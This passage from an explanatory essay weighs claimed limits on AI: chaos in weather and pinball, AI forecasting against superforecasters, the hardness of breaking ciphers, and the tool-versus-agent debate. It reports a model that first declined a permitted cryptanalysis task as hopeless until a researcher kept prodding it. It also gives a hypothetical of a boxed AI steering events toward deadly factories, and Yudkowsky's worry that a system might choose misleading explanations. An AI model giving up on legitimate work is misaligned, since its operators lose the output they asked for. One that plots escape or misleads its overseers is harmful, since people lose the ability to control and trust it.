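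The problem is that the method uses the outcome it is supposed to predict. It searches an enormous number of slightly different starting points for one whose forecast matches that outcome. This starting point may be closer to the atmosphere's actual state, or it may just compensate for GraphCast's errors. To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's improved by 62%.

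Their next experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the case further. They left the starting conditions alone and slightly altered GraphCast itself for each forecast. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. A separate alteration for each day of the forecast cut it by 87%. So a good fit isn't enough to tell whether the measurements or the model was at fault. When the researchers accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also helped Pangu-Weather, those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, so some of the correction may be genuine. But they now doubt that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. They could make a much stronger case by finding such starting conditions before the weather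 happened, but they don't yet know how to do that.

### Acting without a long forecast

Professional pinball players mostly keep the ball away from the part of the table where its path is chaotic. They catch it with the flippers, hold it, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Heninger's pinball article describes this technique, which is a counterexample to the article's claim that nobody can plan a reliably successful strategy for a game whose course they can't predict. We can therefore infer little from the 12-bounce limit about how many points a good player, human or artificial, can score.

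Avoiding chaos works when there is a predictable route to the goal. A grower who builds a greenhouse doesn't need to forecast next month's hail. Some ways of avoiding chaos require no further measurement, but the pinball player has to keep watching the ball to catch it before it drifts back among the discs. Avoidance fails when the goal itself requires predicting chaotic behavior, as when someone has to say three weeks ahead which town a hurricane will hit.

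A second way around the limit is to predict a system's statistics instead of its path. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and use the share that show rain as the chance of rain. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine before an extreme event once its probability passes a threshold they chose in advance. Each new forecast of this kind needs fresh measurements, while long-run averages, such as how many storms reach a coast in a decade, mostly need past records and an occasional check that nothing has changed.

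Heninger and Johnson accept that this often works, but point out two exceptions. The statistics of some systems change unpredictably, and other systems can settle into different patterns depending on how they start, so past records may be misleading. Statistics also help less when a single outcome matters. An insurer may only need to know that 1% of houses will flood, but a homeowner wants to know whether their own house will.

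Control gets around the limit most directly. Suppose an agent measures a system with error m and corrects it at intervals of length s. Between corrections the error grows to

m · e^(Ls)

and then drops back to about m. The total running time doesn't appear in this expression, so the agent needs to predict only as far as its next correction. Imagine a device that measures the pinball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudges it back on course. With nearly head-on hits, it would face an error of about half a millimetre at the next disc, whether that was the third bounce or the three-thousandth. Without the nudges, it would lose track of the ball after about three.

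Controlling a chaotic system requires continual measurement and corrections that are fast and strong enough. According to AI Impacts, the controller must be able to push on the system in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than one Lyapunov time. Engineers meet this condition in experimental fusion reactors, where magnets respond within milliseconds to hold an unstable plasma in place. Weather is much harder to control. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes it as partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, but only with daily adjustments. A small push can have large effects in the atmosphere, but so can unmeasured gusts of wind. To steer a storm, an agent would have to know which push to give and then keep correcting for other disturbances.

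Some systems can also be controlled without measurement. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so nobody has to watch the pendulum or correct it. This method requires altering the system itself, which is easier with a machine than with a continent's weather.

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of events with no chance to correct it. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice. This affects the next conversation, and so on, until people build factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could calculate such a chain in advance, but an AI that could observe and respond to each step wouldn't need to.

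### Forecasting human affairs

The same AI Impacts page discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that applies this to work. They think detailed prediction helps most with short-term goals, while long-term ones, such as running a company, depend more on rules of thumb. A superintelligent AI might then have little advantage over a chief executive with AI advisers. They cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts is not convinced, because leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the data equally well. Finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, so chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without eliminating it.

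Narayanan and Kapoor make an easier claim to test, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams. They think much of the error in forecasting political events is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which generally disagrees with them, calls the prediction a great test case and admits finding no decisive refutation.

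AI has caught up quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are AI models with scaffolds built for forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Contest | Bots' score relative to professionals | Statistically significant? |
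|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result leaves open a modest advantage for either team, because its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points. People still did better individually, with four of the ten professionals finishing ahead of every bot. But professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

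The Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and AI systems, was similarly close. In spring, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He works with one of the companies that build the bots.

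Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting such events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

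That comparison has a serious weakness, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with humans' past performance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Another difficulty is that entrants receive the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard reliably beat that price, so copying it would have been a very good strategy.

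Claims that AI beat superforecasters even earlier deserve less weight. As *AI forecasting in 2026* explains, they came from tests on questions whose answers were already known, and information about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched trained forecasters but not clearly surpassed them. But most of the bots' 20-point deficit in 2025 disappeared within a year, so it can't have been irreducible. If AI forecasting stays at the human level while AI improves at other things, the case for a natural ceiling will get stronger. Astral Codex Ten predicted in July 2026 that the direction would be fairly clear within a year and the answer decisive within two.

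### Whether low scores show chaos or missing data

A forecasting score can't reveal why a forecaster was wrong. Suppose every question in a contest has an outcome that is truly random, with a 9% chance of going the less likely way. A perfect forecaster would always answer 91% or 9%, and would expect a Brier score of

0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.082

which is almost exactly the superforecasters' score. Now suppose instead that somebody already knows every outcome, but the public evidence points the wrong way 9% of the time. A forecaster with only the public evidence should give the same answers and would get the same score. The error looks irreducible in both cases, but in the second one a leaked memo could remove it.

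Many political questions resemble the second case. If a cabinet has already decided to call an early election, the remaining uncertainty comes from secrecy. Others are closer to the first, such as a vote that depends on turnout in one district on a stormy day. AI Impacts thinks markets probably involve some chaos, but suggests treating them as "anti-inductive", meaning that traders erase any pattern they find by acting on it. A market can therefore be hard to predict even if small errors don't grow exponentially.

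When people and AI forecast equally well, that isn't good evidence that chaos limits prediction, because they mostly read the same public sources. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that a new project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement may show only that all three had similar evidence. If AI clearly beat people who had the same evidence, that would show that people had not reached the limit of what can be predicted.

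Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by varying what forecasters know. A tournament might give half of its teams confidential information, such as a campaign's private polls or a ministry's draft decisions, at several points before each event. If one document removed most of the error, the problem would be missing data. If each tenfold improvement in the data extended the teams' forecasts by only a fixed number of days, the results would match the logarithmic pattern that chaos produces.

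## Whether cryptography and other hard computations stay out of reach

Chaos limits prediction because measurements are never perfect. A codebreaker often has perfect data, such as the exact text of an encrypted message, and lacks only a fast enough way to work out what it means. Srinivasan treats the two cases alike when he writes that the mathematical limit on AI holds "provably". For cryptography that is mostly wrong, because he combines three claims whose evidence differs greatly:

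1. No algorithm can solve certain problems in general. Mathematicians have proved this.
2. Certain problems do have a method of solution, but it takes a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For most of the important ones, this is a conjecture.
3. Particular ciphers, such as those that protect bank payments, resist attack. The evidence is that many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

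### Problems that no algorithm can solve

*What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can always predict correctly whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. It would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run for ever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor can't exist. A faster computer or a more intelligent program wouldn't help, because the same contradiction would arise.

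No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Nor can any algorithm calculate, for every text, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that if a machine can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic, there are statements those axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

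These theorems rule out only a method that works for every input, as Zhang emphasises, and particular cases can be easy. A schoolchild can find that x = 3 and y = 4 solve x² + y² = 25, and can see that x² = 2 has no whole-number solution. Very little of the work people might give an agent requires a method that works for every input.

### Problems that seem to take too long

Most computations that people call hard can in principle be solved by trying every possibility, but there are too many to try. Suppose a school wants to arrange its lessons so that no teacher or class has to be in two places at once. A computer can check a finished timetable in a moment, but 300 lessons with 40 possible hours for each give 40³⁰⁰ possible timetables, a number with 481 digits.

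P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nearly all complexity theorists think that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved that this limit exists.

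Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that any cipher is secure. It would mean only that, for some problems, every fast method fails on some inputs. A method could still succeed on all but one input in a trillion, and a cipher with that weakness would be useless because an attacker could find almost every key. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means that problems chosen at random in a certain way are nearly always hard. The difficulty of factoring, for example, depends on how the numbers are chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random number is easy at least half the time. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing messages, uses only products of two large random primes, which seem to be hard to factor nearly every time.

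Whoever sets a cryptographic problem must also know its answer, so that the intended reader can decrypt the message. Cryptographers therefore look for one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse on average. Multiplying two large primes appears to be one. A proof that any one-way function exists would also prove P ≠ NP, but the reverse doesn't follow, so cryptography depends on a stronger conjecture. Zhang adds that a good cipher has to hide the whole message, because some bits of a secret may be easy to guess even if an attacker can't recover all of it.

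A proof that P = NP would not necessarily break encryption either. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently computers could then solve the problems it relies on. If the best method took n¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size n, theorists would count it as quick, but a problem of size 256 would take 256¹⁰⁰ = 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer to carry out.

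Practical problems are often easier than the worst case. Programs that check chip designs routinely solve logic puzzles with millions of variables because puzzles from real engineering tend to have a structure that the programs can exploit, even though the same kind of puzzle is hopeless in the worst case. Some problems also don't need the best possible answer. A school, for example, can use a timetable that is good enough. The theory of hard problems therefore gives little reason to expect AI to fail at scheduling, logistics or design. The theory matters most when an opponent deliberately picks hard cases, as cryptographers do.

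### How long it would take to break AES and RSA

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. In the version called AES-128, the key is a string of 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ / 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average it would find the right key about halfway through. The same imaginary machine gives a rough yardstick for other attacks, although a "step" can mean more work in one attack than in another:

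| Steps | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2³⁸ | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 seconds |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2¹²⁸ | 10¹³ years |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 10²⁷⁵ years |

Longer keys add little work for the user and a great deal for the attacker. AES-256 has 14 rounds of scrambling where AES-128 has ten, so it takes about 40% more work to use, but it has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys. Physics sets something close to a limit, in principle, on searching through all of them. Suppose that trying a key erases only one bit of information. At the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 4 × 10⁵⁶ joules, roughly three trillion times the energy that the Sun will give out in its lifetime. This calculation would not apply to a computer that erased nothing. More importantly, it applies only to trying keys one after another,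 and no theorem rules out a shortcut.

RSA shows how much a shortcut can achieve. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N can calculate the private key, then read messages or forge signatures. For a 2048-bit key, dividing N by every possible factor would take up to about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The best known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

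exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. For a 1024-bit N, ln N is about 710 and ln ln N about 6.56, so the formula gives e^60.1, or 1.3 × 10²⁶. For a 2048-bit N it gives e^81.0, or 1.5 × 10³⁵. Doubling the length of the key therefore multiplies the work by about a billion. The formula leaves out a slowly changing factor, so its ratios are more reliable than its totals.

Mathematicians have already cut the work of breaking a 2048-bit RSA key from 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to about 1.5 × 10³⁵, or 2¹¹⁷, but they have found nothing comparable against AES. People compensate by using long RSA keys. RSA is more exposed because it needs a problem with a neat mathematical structure, which lets the key's owner reverse the calculation but may also help an attacker.

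The conjecture that factoring is hard covers only ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could factor quickly using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, but no such machine exists yet. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, lists 21 as the largest number that anyone has factored with Shor's method.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that came from its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a contest run by NIST, the US standards body, for signatures that quantum computers could not forge.

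The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest size, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger sizes remain impractical to attack, and the work still grows exponentially with key length. But HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which would remove many of the advantages that made it attractive.

Finding, developing and testing the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model calls. Several copies of the model worked together in a scaffold. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, while another pursued it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Earlier researchers had laid some of the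 groundwork by proving what an attacker would need to find, though they did not know whether HAWK contained it. The result was easy to check, because anyone could run the attack and see whether it recovered a key.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. Cryptographers often study such versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. The new attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best previous one, but it doesn't work on the full cipher. Nobody could carry it out even against seven rounds, because the attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ a second. Even with an 800-fold speedup, searching for a full AES-128 key at the same rate would take about 13 billion years, close to the age of the universe.

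At first the model made little attempt at an attack, writing that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and that nothing easy remained to find. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting", after which the model rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas. Once the researcher had suggested the seven-round version, the model received only three more substantive messages: an instruction to stop looking for simple attacks, a refusal to let it switch to a different cipher, and a reminder that the aim was a hard and original result. The attack took about a week and a billion output tokens, and cost about $100,000.

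The researcher's messages contained no mathematics, but without them the model would probably have stopped before finding the attack. Checking the attack then took much longer than finding it. Nobody can run it, so two researchers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month learning enough cryptography to be confident that it was correct.

Anthropic reported further attacks, again on weakened ciphers. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, whereas the model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. According to the company, models could not analyse even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. These results show rapid progress in research that experts find difficult, but none of the attacks endangered a system in use.

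Attackers can also bypass the mathematics. Anthropic had already found that the same model could discover programming errors in major encryption libraries. Such an error can let an attacker in however strong the cipher is, so the 10¹³ years it would take to guess an AES key is a poor guide to how long a particular company's data will stay secret.

### The RSA records of September

AI agents also helped factor larger numbers than any publicly factored before. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that the record, 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. *Is RSA broken?*, which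 also lists an 895-bit number, attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

By the formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Compared with 896 bits, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work and a 2048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of chips. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and investment, which together multiply computing power by 3.75 a year, a 35-billion-fold increase in computing power would take about 18 years, and investment is unlikely to keep growing so fast for so long. NIST already plans to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, so a break before 2035 would probably require a better method of factoring or a quantum computer.

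### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some hard computations must take. It concerns logic puzzles in which each variable is true or false and each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "Ann works the early shift, or Ben works the late one, or the shop is shut". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying them all, but these still took exponential time. The hypothesis held that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

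On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions of such puzzles in subexponential time. For every positive c, however small, the algorithm's running time eventually falls below 2^(cn). Counting the solutions also reveals whether there are any, so the algorithm is enough to refute the hypothesis. Over decades, theorists had proved that many other problems have no fast method if the hypothesis is true. Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer show that the problems are hard.

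The algorithm has had no practical effect so far. The day after the announcement, Szeider used OpenAI's paper to calculate, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does better than trying every combination. The version with the best bound needs 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the puzzle), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits. On any puzzle that would fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm simply tries every combination. Szeider also checked the formal statement that OpenAI had verified with proof software, and found that it correctly expresses a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

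A galactic algorithm beats its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Suppose, for example, that an old method takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2^(1,000√n). The new one is subexponential, because √n grows more slowly than n. But 1,000√n is smaller than n only when n exceeds a million, and by then both methods need more than 2^1,000,000 steps, too many for any computer to finish.

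The refutation also leaves open whether P ≠ NP. A subexponential running time can still grow faster than every fixed power of n, as 2^(1,000√n) does, so a problem can take less than exponential time to solve and still not be in P.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal research version of Claude. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the ciphers depend on the difficulty of finding certain points in it. Lattices are the basis of two of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and its companion for signatures, ML-DSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). One of the four papers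 presents a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that underlies both standards. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, saw the work two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Using it against the standards would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even the smallest versions would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, on a machine that nobody has built. The panel found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

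The theoretical result is still striking, because for lattices of a fixed rank (number of components), the running time grows much more slowly than an exponential. It is n raised to a power proportional to log n, where n is the size of each component. The standards set n at 256, so if every constant is ignored, the formula would give 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴, which is manageable. The actual running time exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰ because the parts that such formulas leave out are enormous. The speed-up also appears only as n grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components.

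CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. There are precedents for both outcomes. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published a method for linear programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, that was fast in theory but slow in practice. Within five years Narendra Karmarkar had a method that was fast in both. The theoretically fastest methods for multiplying large tables of numbers have also improved for decades, but they are still galactic, meaning that they beat ordinary methods only on tables too large to occur in practice.

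People trust a cipher because attempts to break it have failed, so CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. It treats Anthropic's failure to improve attacks on less structured lattices, together with the three supporting papers, as meaningful evidence that systems based on those lattices are secure.

### What the December disclosures establish

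While CIRG was studying the lattice papers, a rumour spread that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk had heard it "from a few people" and that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing it. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) noted that no AI company had confirmed it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had done most to make the rumour known. According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), he wrote on 27 November that the breakthrough he had specific information about would pose no imminent danger to any system in use. Nobody has published a fast factoring method or shown that they can break a 2048-bit key.

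Better-supported news came on 2 December, when the NSA (the US agency for codes and codebreaking) and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

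Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. As of 6 December, it was also unclear whether the discoveries break the mathematical assumptions behind those systems or only weaken them, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from people outside the companies. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, infers from the NSA's advice that the discovery may be a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses alongside or instead of RSA. A source whom the security expert Bruce Schneier considers reliable told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

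The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the imaginary machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need 40,000 years for each key. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the machine would need two weeks. Both figures are hypothetical, and no public evidence shows which is closer to the truth, or whether elliptic curves are involved at all.

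The secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the discovery, but the companies' actions suggest that it is serious. They have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The warning was also unusual, and a mathematical cryptographer told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that it had surprised him. Even a slow attack can justify hurrying because, as the NSA points out, adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. However, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

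Before December, AI could be said to have overturned a conjectured limit while leaving every deployed cipher intact. Two companies now report that AI has helped to weaken at least one deployed system by an unknown amount, although nobody has publicly broken a deployed cipher. Srinivasan's premise about ciphers is still true of most encrypted messages, which neither a person nor an AI can read without the key, but it describes the present state of attack and defence rather than a proved limit on AI.

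### Ciphers built on proved limits

If AI can undermine conjectures that certain problems are hard, cryptographers might prefer to rely on theorems. Zhang hopes they can build ciphers on problems that no algorithm can solve in general, an approach Zhang calls post-AI cryptography. Zhang presents this as a research agenda and acknowledges the difficulty. An undecidable problem has infinitely many cases, and the theorem that no algorithm solves them all no longer applies once the designer limits the problem to the finite cases a cipher needs, which its owner must be able to solve quickly. Zhang's example cipher uses a system of quadratic equations that a computer could in principle solve by trying every possible answer, so its security depends on another unproved assumption that a problem is hard.

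The most promising link between cryptography and a single computational problem concerns finding the shortest program that prints a given text. Requiring the program to finish within a time limit makes the problem solvable by exhaustive search. In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions, on which much of cryptography depends, exist exactly when a version of this time-limited problem is hard on average, but their theorem doesn't show that it is hard.

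In principle, no future AI could break the one-time pad, an old cipher in which the sender combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. An encrypted five-letter word could equally well stand for "north" or "south", and an attacker could not work out which with any amount of intelligence or computing power. The cipher is inconvenient, however, because the two sides must first exchange, in secret, as much key as they will ever send in messages. Most people therefore use ciphers with short keys and accept the risk that somebody will find a shortcut for breaking them.

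The dispute over particular ciphers would be easier to settle than the theoretical one. A company that could break RSA-2048 could prove it by publishing the two factors of a 2048-bit challenge number that has been public for more than 20 years. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them. For the undisclosed discoveries, the companies could name the affected systems and say how many steps an attack takes without revealing how it works. Tangermann reports that the cryptographer Yu Yu told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should announce that it exists, withhold the details, and give the world time to replace the vulnerable systems.

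## Whether AI systems need people to set and steer their work

The agents that attacked AES did the mathematics, but they would probably have stopped early if a researcher hadn't kept telling them to go on. People who say that AI depends on prompting often have such cases in mind, but "prompting" covers three contributions: choosing the goal, starting the work, and sometimes correcting its course before it is finished. An agent could manage one of these alone and still need people for the others. When people do supply one, it may be because the agent can't, or because its makers and employers prefer to do it themselves.

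Starting work without a person takes very little ability. A model does nothing until it receives an input, but a timer or an incoming email can supply one. Agents that wait for a person's instructions do so because developers built them that way. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's agent Devin can watch a company's chat channel and start on a problem without being asked, or investigate a sudden rise in errors in running software. Cognition's Silas Alberti expects 90% of agent sessions to begin in such ways within a year or two. He sells agents, and the article promotes the model behind them, so his forecast is weak evidence of how common this will be.

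Choosing a goal is harder to classify. Models can propose goals; any chatbot will list ten ways for a bakery to earn more, for example. Proposing good goals takes judgement. The research agents that Kapoor and Narayanan tested dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, which suggests that models often lack that judgement. Whether the bakery should let an agent choose its goals is a separate question of authority, since the owner bears the losses.

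### The argument over tool AI

People were arguing about whether capable AI would have to act by itself long before today's agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worried about dangerous AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's more formal version, in which both kinds of system calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given data D. A tool then describes A to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all software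 could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that much software already acts without human approval. A computer rearranges its memory without it, and a trading program places its orders in microseconds because a person's advice would cost more than it was worth. He also thought describing A to the user was much harder than it sounded. If a system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, nobody can check that by reading the sequence. If programmers design the system to pick whichever explanation leads to the best outcome, that explanation may be misleading.

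Today's scaffolds partly support Karnofsky, because a programmer can make the same model work more like Google Maps. During the login repair, for example, the programmer can set the scaffold to display each of the model's requests and wait for approval. But Karnofsky's scheme assumes that the data are complete before planning starts. The model can't choose its third step until it has seen the test results from its second, so a version that only gives advice may have to consult the programmer forty times.

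Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, builds an argument from competition on this cost. Suppose a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

which can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so no improvement in the algorithm can more than double its speed. The better the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person. Chess went through this change. People who picked among a program's suggested moves used to add a good deal to its strength, but from about 2007 games increasingly turned on their mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

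Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to examine next learns faster than one that receives a fixed set of data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,000 temperature settings a material begins to crack. If it picks settings at random, it might need about a thousand tests to come within a setting or so of the answer. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so it should never do worse than one.

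Gwern acknowledges that this last step assumes the agent has learned when to hold back. The point about learning is sound, but it concerns a different kind of action from the one Karnofsky wanted to leave to people. A system that picks the next temperature to test is acting in Gwern's sense, but an engineer can still use its conclusions to decide what to build. Faster learning is a reason to let AI choose steps within a project, but not to let it choose which project to pursue.

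Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, draws roughly the same line. He expects competition to push people into giving AI control of tactical decisions where speed matters, such as steering a missile or making a trade. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. For example, American planners have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for a very fast response. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged". He also thinks general ability can come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of task-focused systems, some of which develop new services. The collection can produce agents but doesn't need one to run it.

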